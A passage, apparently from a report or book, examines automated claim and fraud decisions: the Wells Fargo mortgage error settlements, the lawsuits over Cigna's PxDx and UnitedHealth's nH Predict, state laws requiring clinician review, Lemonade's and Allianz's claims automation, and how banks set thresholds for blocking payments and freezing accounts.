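In September 2018, Wells Fargo began sending affected borrowers apologies and cheques. Ryder received $15,000, more than six years after the first refusal. The bank also offered mediation to people who thought the payment was too low.

Borrowers who had lost their homes sued for more. The bank had already paid 512 of them about $15 million in total, and it agreed to pay another $18.5 million, including legal fees. Individual payments ranged from $14,000 to $120,000. The bank later settled with more people who had lost homes for $21.8 million. Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers* gives the total for both settlements as $40.3 million. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021) proposed a separate $12 million settlement for other borrowers affected by the error. Keller Rohrback,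 one of the law firms involved, said there were roughly 1,830 of them, which works out to about $6,600 each before fees.

The two sides disagreed about how to value a lost home. Most of the foreclosures happened when house prices were very low and many borrowers owed more than their homes would sell for. Wells Fargo argued that the loss should be measured at the time of foreclosure, when it was close to zero. The borrowers' expert put the lost equity, meaning the value of the homes above the debt, at $37.9 million, and their lawyers argued for using current home values. Suppose a family owed $200,000 on a house worth $180,000 when the bank foreclosed. By the bank's measure they lost nothing, but if the house later rose to $300,000, they missed out on the gain.

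Other losses were harder to include in a group claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020) limited the claim to lost equity and declined to treat emotional distress as a common issue, because distress depended on each borrower's circumstances. The first settlement reserved $1 million for severe distress. The mediator assigned to assess these claims expected about 50, or an average of $20,000 each. The borrowers also spent years with damaged credit records, which made it harder to borrow or rent.

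It is also hard to know how many people would have kept their homes without the error. IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports the bank's position that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. The case of James Chambers of New Jersey partly supports that view. The bank refused him a loan modification in May 2013 and granted one when he applied again, but he later fell behind on the new payments and lost the home. The count of 545 foreclosures also leaves out people such as Ryder and Mann, who sold their homes in short sales, where the lender accepts less than the full debt, so it is only a rough guide to how many homes were lost because of the error.

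Harm that a bank can reverse costs much less to put right. The CFPB also found that Wells Fargo had frozen the accounts of more than a million customers, largely because an automated system had flagged suspicious deposits for employees to review. Customers waited at least two weeks on average to get their money back, which can be serious for someone with rent to pay. Compensation was roughly $160 per customer, compared with about $24,000 per account for the mortgage error.

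These figures give a rough idea of when a check before foreclosure is worth its cost. The borrowers' expert estimated that they lost at most $65 million, or about $127,000 for each of the 512 people. Suppose an independent recalculation costs $200, catches 90% of errors and almost never turns a correct refusal into a wrong approval. The check would then pay for itself if more than about one foreclosure in 570 were wrong. If the bank counts only the $12,800 per customer that it first set aside, the threshold rises to about one in 58. At an error rate of one in 100, the bank would save money by skipping the check, but borrowers would lose far more than the bank saved.

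## Health insurance claims refused in batches at Cigna and UnitedHealth

A check before foreclosure would have helped Wells Fargo's borrowers only if the employee doing it had consulted the original documents. Many US states require a similar check in health insurance, where a doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Policyholders have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest US health insurers, alleging that software in effect made these decisions. Both companies deny it, and neither case has gone to trial.

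### How Cigna's PxDx works

When an American doctor bills an insurer for a blood test, the bill carries one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. For certain procedures, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts as justifying them. Its PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks the codes on the bill against that list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna and can refuse it as not medically necessary.

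Like the Wells Fargo software, PxDx applies fixed rules and doesn't learn from data. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Most programmers would call a fixed procedure for matching codes an algorithm, but the dispute about the doctors' role doesn't depend on whether PxDx is one.

The investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal Cigna records on how quickly the doctors worked. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, equivalent to 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. Three medical directors made roughly 264,000 of the refusals. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients'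 files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer statement, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels, and only after the patient has had the treatment. It pays 94% of these claims automatically, and the refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. The patient's doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna says most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for a refused claim.

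These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 6% of claims fail to match, 300,000 refusals would come from about 5 million claims. Cigna and ProPublica disagree about what the doctors do with that 6%. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that, according to the company, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. At the average speed in the internal records, a doctor would finish a batch of 50 in one minute.

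### The refusal of a $350 blood test

In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test. The test confirmed a deficiency, which can lead to osteoporosis. Cigna refused to pay for the test in a letter signed by a medical director who, according to ProPublica, refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Such a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and decided that the test had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

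Cigna defends its rule by citing research that vitamin D tests don't improve treatment unless the patient has a specific diagnosis that calls for one. But a rule that is right for most patients can be wrong for someone with unexplained bone pain, and a reviewer can't identify such exceptions from a pair of codes.

### Why refusing became cheaper than paying

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Refusing a claim normally involved a nurse and then a doctor, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars, but PxDx reduced that cost to almost nothing.

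In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated in an internal presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. A doctor's full review would have cancelled the saving if it had cost $135 per claim, so the choice was between paying these claims without a review and refusing them with hardly any. Cigna added the test to the list, although it had acknowledged in the presentation that the refusals would create "a negative customer experience".

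Muney defends the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna repeated that description in its motion to dismiss a later lawsuit. The company also says the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims. Ron Howrigon, another former executive, told ProPublica that PxDx was "a system built to deny claims", because Cigna had paid such claims before.

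### The lawsuit against Cigna

Six policyholders are suing Cigna in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a case that began in July 2023. When an insurer asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit like this, the judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. A ruling that a claim can proceed therefore doesn't establish that the insurer did what the plaintiffs allege.

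In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), ruled on three claims:

- It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the policyholders hadn't identified the terms in their health plans that covered their treatments. They could amend it and try again.
- It let three of the six continue with a claim that Cigna breached its duty to run their health plans according to the plans' terms.
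- It let two of them continue with a claim under California's law against unfair competition.

The health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because this conflicted with the plan's plain language. California law also requires a clinician to make such decisions. The policyholders allege that doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a claim, and the judge wrote that this would be too little time even to oversee the algorithm.

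Cigna won on the one point where the court weighed evidence. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that no such letter existed for three of the six policyholders, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the court found no genuine dispute that Cigna had refused their claims in some other way. Another policyholder, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but the name alone doesn't tell a patient how much a doctor was involved in the decision, and Rentsch says he learned what PxDx was only from ProPublica's article in 2023.

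By August 2026, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh were the only named plaintiffs left. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other policyholders as a class. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

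### How nH Predict estimates a patient's stay

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns more expensive care and a more complicated tool. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65, and some members get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans cover post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after a hospital treats a broken hip. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, manages this care using a tool called nH Predict.

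nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the new patient will need. Its database covers about six million people, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

Such an estimate can be accurate on average and still be wrong for many individuals. It might predict a 20-day stay for an 85-year-old with a broken hip, while a physiotherapist may know that this patient lives alone up two flights of stairs and can't yet climb them. Past stays may also be a poor guide to need. If some earlier patients left because their insurer stopped paying, a tool trained on their stays would recommend stays that are too short.

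Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, Potter reports, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other policyholders allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and made employees follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs.

Internal naviHealth documents that the health news site STAT obtained provide some support for this. Potter writes that they set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, an employee could still extend a few stays. For example, if the tool gave every patient 20 days and one in ten needed 22, two extra days for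 just those patients would raise the average stay by 1% and use up the whole allowance. A target like this would make it hardest to correct the tool when it underestimated many patients' needs at once.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. The company says a medical director reviews the patient's clinical information before every refusal. According to an earlier court opinion, UnitedHealth denied "any use" of nH Predict, but the 2026 memorandum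 describes how care coordinators use it, so the dispute is now about its influence on refusals.

Even if a physician makes every refusal, the tool could affect which patients a physician considers refusing. A coordinator under pressure to match the estimates might refer a patient on day 19 of a 20-day estimate but not one on day 19 of a 30-day estimate. Whether that happened depends on how UnitedHealth managed its coordinators, which the public documents don't conclusively show.

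### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* began in Minnesota in November 2023 with state-law claims, which grew to seven after an amendment. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of them because federal Medicare law overrides state rules on how these plans decide claims. The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that its "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made coverage decisions, and the court can check whether that was true without deciding whether each refusal was medically right.

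UnitedHealth also argued that the plaintiffs should have finished Medicare's four-stage appeals process before suing, which none of them had done. The judge excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final stage so that no case ever finished. The court hasn't found that UnitedHealth did this, only that appeals would be futile if it did.

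The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose internal records going back as far as 2017. They include documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from acquiring naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about post-acute care. It doesn't have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about whether staff could disagree with nH Predict, but less about how often its estimates were wrong. UnitedHealth got an extra month to comply, until 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

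The March order cites a 2024 report by US Senate investigators, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the tool's effect can't be separated from theirs. The increase also doesn't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

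In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs say customers paid for human review that they didn't get, so their insurance was worth less than its price. This measure of harm, set out in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), would apparently not require proof that a particular refusal was medically wrong. On 10 August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the request came more than a year after the deadline, but the judge allowed it on 1 September. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Three days after the judge's decision, UnitedHealth denied any liability in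 its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

### What successful appeals reveal about errors

News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against these refusals. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

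Broader figures have the same problem. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee chair said that about one in five refusals by Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were appealed, and 80% of those were overturned. PxDx refusals are a different kind of decision, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal them.

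Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal 120 of them, and 96 appeals succeed. The table gives two possible explanations, assuming every appeal is decided correctly.

| | If 200 refusals were wrong | If 600 refusals were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused patients who appeal and win | 96 | 96 |
| Correctly refused patients who appeal and lose | 24 | 24 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
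| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 104 | 504 |

The insurer's appeal records would be identical whether 48% of wrongly refused patients appeal, as in the first case, or only 16%, as in the second. Based on these records alone, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.6%, if none of the patients who didn't appeal had a valid claim, to 97.6%, if all of them did.

Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Those with strong evidence or a helpful doctor have more reason to try, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate across all refusals. But some wrongly refused patients are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Even Van Terheyden, a physician, needed two appeals to recover $350.

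A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have added a missing record that would have changed the insurer's first decision. The effect on the patient is much the same, but in these cases the insurer should ask for the record before refusing the claim. A better model or a more attentive reviewer might make no difference.

An insurer could estimate its real error rate by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 300 would give the rate to within about six percentage points, enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 60%. At $300 a review, the sample would cost $90,000.

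Appeals also correct few errors when few people use them. If 30% of PxDx refusals were wrong and 5% of patients appealed, appeals could correct at most one wrong refusal in six, even if every appeal came from a wrongly refused patient and succeeded. Appeals also give the insurer little financial reason to be careful. Howrigon described the temptation to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Suppose the average refused claim is worth $350, 5% of patients appeal, four in five of them win, and each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle. The average refusal then saves the insurer $350 and costs it $29 in handling appeals and paying the claims that win, whether or not the refusal was right.

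A successful appeal over a vitamin D test puts things right, because the patient has already had the test and gets the money back. But a patient in a nursing facility still needs care when UnitedHealth refuses to keep paying, and has to leave or pay privately during the appeal. Money paid later can't undo an injury that got worse in the meantime. The Minnesota judge gave this as a reason for letting the plaintiffs sue before they had finished their appeals.

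### Why a signature can catch almost no errors

To correct an error, a reviewer has to look at the case, have enough information to recognise the error, and be free to change the result. The chance that an error is corrected is roughly the product of the chances of these three things, so if any one of them is close to zero, almost no errors are corrected.

Suppose a doctor opens 2% of the files, recognises 80% of the errors in them, and corrects 90% of those. Of every 1,000 wrong refusals, the doctor corrects about 14. Better training might raise the recognition rate to 100%, but that would add only four more. Opening every file, even without better training, would bring the total to 720.

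If ProPublica's sources are right, PxDx left Cigna's doctors without time or information. They signed refusals without opening files, and two of them said the claims they received lacked basic details such as the patient's gender. Cigna also sent medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The allegation against UnitedHealth is mainly that staff were not free to disagree with the estimate. A nurse who has met the patient and read the whole file may know that the estimate is too short, but that knowledge won't help the patient if the nurse risks discipline for acting on it.

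Signing refusals in batches is a different problem from automation bias. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds hasn't considered the cases, so warnings about trusting software too much would achieve little.

Review that catches no errors may do harm, because a doctor's signature suggests to patients that a doctor has judged their case, which could discourage them from appealing. It can also mislead managers. If doctors agree with 99.9% of the software's refusals, the software may be excellent, or the doctors may not be checking it. An insurer can tell which is true by recording which files its doctors open and for how long, and by testing the doctors on known errors.

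Careful review of every small claim may still cost more than it is worth. An insurer could then openly automate the refusal, tell the patient's doctor which information is missing, and make it easy to resubmit the claim. Cigna says it already tells doctors in PxDx letters that they can resubmit with another diagnosis code. Openly automating refusals would be more honest than having a doctor sign them without a review, but an insurer can't lawfully do so where state law or the insurance contract promises that a doctor will decide.

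### State laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It bars AI, algorithms and "other software tools" from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, so arguing that its software isn't an algorithm would help an insurer little. Only a physician or another qualified clinician can make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. AI tools used in these reviews also can't rely solely on data about a group of patients, which would rule out using an average stay to decide how long a particular patient needs care.

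Other states have passed similar laws. Texas has prohibited automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly" since September 2025. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the problem of doctors signing refusals without reviewing them. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

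The laws are too recent for good evidence of their effect, but California's experience before 2025 is discouraging. The state already required a clinician to make these decisions while PxDx was in use, yet the policyholders allege that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in bulk. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with that state's rules. Regulators would need records of how reviewers work to know whether they were rubber-stamping decisions.

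State laws also leave out many patients. The Minnesota ruling held that federal law overrides state standards for coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so a law like California's probably wouldn't have helped Lokken. Many large employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. For plans that an employer buys from an insurer, however, the judge in the California case held that the older clinician requirement could stand because it regulates insurance.

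Where the laws apply and regulators enforce them, insurers may respond by paying more small claims instead of reviewing them. If a real review costs $200 and the claim is for $135, paying is cheaper even when the insurer is certain it could refuse. Some insurers already let software approve claims but never refuse them, and before PxDx, Cigna paid for the nerve test without opening a file. Under that policy, insurers pay for some unnecessary tests, and their customers eventually cover the expense through premiums. For a nursing stay that costs thousands of dollars, a $200 review is cheap, so the insurer has a strong reason to carry it out. The patient benefits, however, only if the reviewer is free to approve more days than the software estimated.

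## Automating only one side of a decision in claims payment and fraud checks

An insurer that lets software approve claims but never refuse them has automated only one side of the decision. Straightforward claims get paid at once, and no customer is denied money they are owed unless a person decides to refuse the claim. Banks often do the reverse with suspicious payments. Their software can block a payment by itself, and the payment is released once a reviewer approves it or the customer confirms it.

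Either way, one kind of error takes effect without review. The insurer accepts that it will wrongly approve some claims, and the bank accepts that it will block some genuine payments. This makes sense if those errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, for the customer as well as the firm.

Automating only one side also depends on people actually reviewing the other. Cigna's PxDx nominally had this design, but if the doctors signed refusals without opening the files, as ProPublica reported, Cigna had in effect automated both approvals and refusals.

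### How Lemonade pays a claim

Lemonade is an American insurer that sells home, renters', pet and car insurance, mostly through an app. In December 2016, a customer claimed for a stolen coat worth $979. According to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Boasts Claims Settlement Speed Record, AI Jim Answers Questions* (2017), the company's software checked the claim against the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim and sent payment instructions to the bank. Lemonade said this took three seconds and called it a world record.

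Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to investors, describes a similar process. The customer reports the loss to a chatbot called AI Jim, records a video explaining what happened, and can add receipts or a police report. The software passes the claim to an employee if it isn't authorised to settle the claim or finds something concerning. The employee sees the customer's insurance history, any warnings of suspicious activity and, where possible, an assessment of whether the policy covers the loss.

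Lemonade says its chatbot takes 96% of first reports without human help, and that about 55% of claims are automated from start to finish, some in as little as two seconds. It also says its cost of handling a pet insurance claim has fallen from $65 to $14, so handling a $60 vet's bill no longer costs more than paying it.

It is less clear whether the software ever refuses a claim. In May 2021, a tweet about "non-verbal cues" in customers' videos led to accusations that Lemonade judged people by their appearance. Lemonade (2021) replied that it had "never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims", because AI has been shown to be biased across different communities. It said it used facial recognition only to flag claims that one person had submitted under several identities, which human investigators then reviewed. Fortune (2021) reported that the company was dismissing its own earlier statements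 about its AI.

Yet Lemonade tells investors in its 2025 annual report that claims are "often paid or declined through our claims bot, AI Jim, within seconds". A person could hardly review a refusal that fast. Lemonade may not count a fixed rule, such as refusing any claim on a lapsed policy, as AI. If so, its promise protects customers less than it seems to, because it would not cover a system like PxDx, which also worked by fixed rules.

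### Refusals inside approved claims

Software that can only approve claims can still refuse part of one. If a vet's invoice lists five treatments and the insurer pays for three, the insurer records the claim as paid even though it has refused to cover two treatments.

State examiners found many mistakes of this general kind at Lemonade. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) covers January 2021 to September 2022. In one random sample of 109 pet claims, apparently all paid, the examiners criticised 35 because Lemonade had investigated poorly and paid too much or too little, or had ignored some items on the invoice. In 23 files, it had not properly explained what it was paying or why it was refusing part of the claim. The sample came from about 13,600 paid claims, of which probably between 23% and 41% were poorly investigated. The mistakes could have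 come from the software, employees or both.

The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Examination Report of Lemonade Insurance Company* (2025) is much more favourable. Examiners checked 138 home, renters' and condominium claims from 2023 and found three violations, all for missing letters about delays. Lemonade may have improved by then, but these claims also differ from pet claims, where an insurer has many chances to get part of the payment wrong on a long invoice.

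An insurer that wants a person to make every refusal should therefore have a person decide partial refusals too. Software could still subtract the excess, the fixed amount the customer agreed to pay, but an employee would check any other reduction to the amount claimed.

### Project Nemo and the time spent waiting for a person

Allianz, a large German insurer, gives its software less authority in Australia. Storms there often cut the power, and many households then claim for spoiled food. In July 2025, Allianz launched Project Nemo, which uses seven AI agents to process spoiled-food claims under A$500. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura in Adelaide, who loses A$250 of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online.

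One agent plans the work and another oversees data security. The other five do the following:

- The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoiled because of severe weather.
- The weather agent looks for severe weather at the time and place of the loss.
- The fraud agent looks for anything suspicious.
- The payout agent works out how much Allianz owes.
- The audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee.

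The employee then decides whether to pay, so with Nemo a human is involved in both approvals and refusals. Allianz adds in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that possible refusals go to experienced claims handlers and that managers compare the AI's outputs with the final outcomes.

Allianz says the claim reaches the employee in less than five minutes and the whole process now takes less than a day, down from about seven days. If Laura gets her money after eight hours, the agents account for about 1% of that time, and she spends most of the rest waiting for the employee or the bank.

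Allianz could shorten that wait by letting software pay simple claims. In its German pet insurance business, it fully automated 49.7% of claims in 2025 and sent uncertain ones to staff. Allianz says customers with simple claims received their money within a few hours, but doesn't say whether the software could also refuse claims.

The review rule from earlier gives a rough estimate of what the employee's review is worth. Suppose 3% of the A$250 claims that Nemo recommends paying are invalid, and the employee catches 60% of those without refusing any valid claims. Each review then saves A$4.50 on average. If a review costs A$10, Allianz would do better to pay these claims automatically unless more than 6.7% of them were invalid.

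### Fraudsters, faults and slower claims

The share of invalid claims may not stay at 3% once people learn that nobody reads small ones. When Lemonade announced its three-second payment, Insurance Post's *Pop goes the bad rep* (2017) reported worries on social media that paying without human involvement would invite fraud. If fraudsters start submitting food claims for A$490 and 10% of claims at that level are invalid, each review saves A$29.40, more than its A$10 cost. Nemo's weather check would help a little because a fraudster can't invent a storm, but anyone in the affected area could pass it.

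A limit on each claim doesn't limit the total loss either. A thousand false claims for A$490 each would cost A$490,000. An insurer can also cap automatic payments per customer and per day, and have an employee check a random sample of claims. If the employee checks one claim in 20, someone who files 20 false claims has a 64% chance of having at least one checked.

Software faults can also cause many wrongful payments, which are hard to recover from customers who have spent the money. Repaying customers is easier. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department found that Lemonade had applied the wrong pricing factor to 26,754 renewals of renters' policies over four years. The company repaid about $370,000, or roughly $14 per renewal.

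Customers whose claims go to staff may have to wait much longer. The Illinois Department of Insurance found that Lemonade took more than 40 days to pay 11 of 107 home claims. Home claims can be complicated, and these may have needed an employee regardless of the software. But customers go without the money while they wait for a decision, just as they would if the insurer had refused the claim.

The insurer also needs enough qualified people for the claims its software can't settle. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2022) alleged claim errors and delays at Lemonade, and claims work done by people without the required licence.

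The delays may also affect some customers more than others. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *When life hands you lemons, a computer judges you* asks whether Lemonade's software might send more claims to staff when the customer has a regional accent or speaks English as a second language. It offers no evidence that this happens. An insurer could test for it by comparing the share of referred claims that turn out to be valid in each group. If the share is 85% for people who speak English as a second language and 60% for everyone else, the software is probably too quick to refer second-language speakers' claims.

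### Blocking a payment before anyone can review it

A customer at the till can't wait for a bank employee to review a card payment, so software has to decide in a fraction of a second. If the payment looks too risky, the software blocks it, and the bank may message the customer to ask whether they made it. A customer who confirms can try again, usually after a short delay. If the software lets a fraudulent payment through, someone may lose the whole amount.

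Fraud is so rare that even good software can raise mostly false alarms. In the card-fraud dataset that Singh and colleagues used, 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, or 170 in every 100,000. Suppose a bank's software blocks 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. It stops 136 frauds and misses 34, but it also blocks 499 genuine payments, so 79% of its blocks are false alarms.

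Asking the customer to confirm a payment works well when a card number has been stolen, because the customer knows whether they made the payment. It works badly when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to send the money, because the customer will then confirm it. It also fails if the thief controls the customer's phone. In those cases, an employee has a better chance of stopping the fraud by phoning the customer on a known landline and asking what the payment is for.

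### Setting the threshold for a block

The bank has to choose how likely fraud must be before the software blocks a payment. Let r be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, B the cost of blocking a genuine payment and F the loss if a fraudulent one goes through. Blocking is worthwhile when r × F is greater than (1 − r) × B, which simplifies to:

r > B / (B + F)

In a hypothetical example, a customer transfers £1,000 to someone they have never paid before. Wrongly blocking the transfer would cost the customer £20 in time and trouble and the bank £5 in staff time. Missing a fraud would cost the bank £20 to deal with the complaint, plus any of the £1,000 that can't be recovered. The bank would recover 60% of the money on average if the payment took a day to arrive, but only 10% if it arrived instantly.

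| Type of payment | Whose losses count | B | F | Block if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day | Bank's and customer's | £25 | £420 | 5.6% |
| Instant | Bank's and customer's | £25 | £920 | 2.6% |
| Instant, victim not reimbursed | Bank's only | £5 | £20 | 20% |
| Instant, victim fully reimbursed | Bank's only | £5 | £920 | 0.5% |

Instant payment roughly halves the threshold, because the bank has less chance to correct a missed fraud. Who bears the loss matters even more. A bank that doesn't have to reimburse victims, and counts only its own losses, would let through a payment with a 15% chance of being fraudulent.

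A duty to reimburse gives the bank a strong reason to stop fraud, but it can then block too many payments. At a threshold of 0.5%, it would block payments with a 1% chance of fraud. For each £920 loss it prevented among those payments, it would block 99 genuine ones, at a total cost of £2,475. Customers would bear £1,980 of that and the bank £495, so the bank would still save more than it lost.

The bank can reduce this conflict by making genuine payments easier to release. If a reliable confirmation took a minute and cut the total cost of a wrongful block to £2, the threshold based on everyone's losses would fall to 0.2%, so blocking at 0.5% would no longer be too strict.

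### Freezing the whole account

Freezing an account can cut a customer off from wages, savings and rent money all at once, whereas a customer whose card payment fails may have another card or some cash.

Wells Fargo's account freezes could have this effect. According to *CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7 Billion*, from at least 2011 to October 2016 the bank automatically froze a customer's entire account when it flagged a deposit as possibly fraudulent. The CFPB blamed a faulty automated filter. More than a million freezes, averaging at least two weeks each, add up to at least 14 million days on which customers couldn't use their accounts.

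The CFPB also found that the bank often had less harmful options. Suppose a customer has £1,800 in wages at the bank, and a suspicious cheque for £400 arrives just before the rent is due. If the bank holds only the cheque, it avoids paying out money it may never receive, and the customer can still pay the rent. Freezing the wages too adds protection only if there is a wider problem, such as a thief who has the customer's password.

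The account holder may know no more about the deposit than the bank does. A Reuters review of complaints to the CFPB, published in Carrier Management (2017), found several customers who reported financial hardship after Wells Fargo unexpectedly froze or closed their accounts. Some complaints described fraudulent deposits of unknown origin, and asking those customers to explain the deposits would have achieved little.

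The threshold for freezing an account should be much higher than for blocking a payment. If a wrongful freeze costs £500 in late rent, bank charges and emergency borrowing, and a missed fraud still costs £920, the chance of fraud has to exceed 35% to justify a freeze. In the card example, only 21% of the blocked payments were fraudulent. An alarm with that accuracy justifies blocking a £1,000 transfer but not freezing an account, unless the freeze would prevent much larger losses.

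The harm also depends on how quickly staff can lift the freeze. If a bank's employees can review 900 frozen accounts a day and a faulty filter raises new freezes from 900 a day to 1,800, the backlog grows by one day's work every day. After two weeks, a customer whose account has just been frozen has to wait two weeks for a review. The fault harms more people and also lengthens the wait for everyone whose account is frozen, including those whose accounts the bank had good reason to check.

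The CFPB brought a similar case against Bank of America for freezing accounts that received unemployment benefits. JD Supra reports that an inaccurate fraud detection program led to the freezes, and that customers had trouble getting them lifted. In July 2022, the bank agreed to compensate customers who had wrongly lost access to their benefits and to pay a $100 million penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations. The OCC fined it another $125 million.

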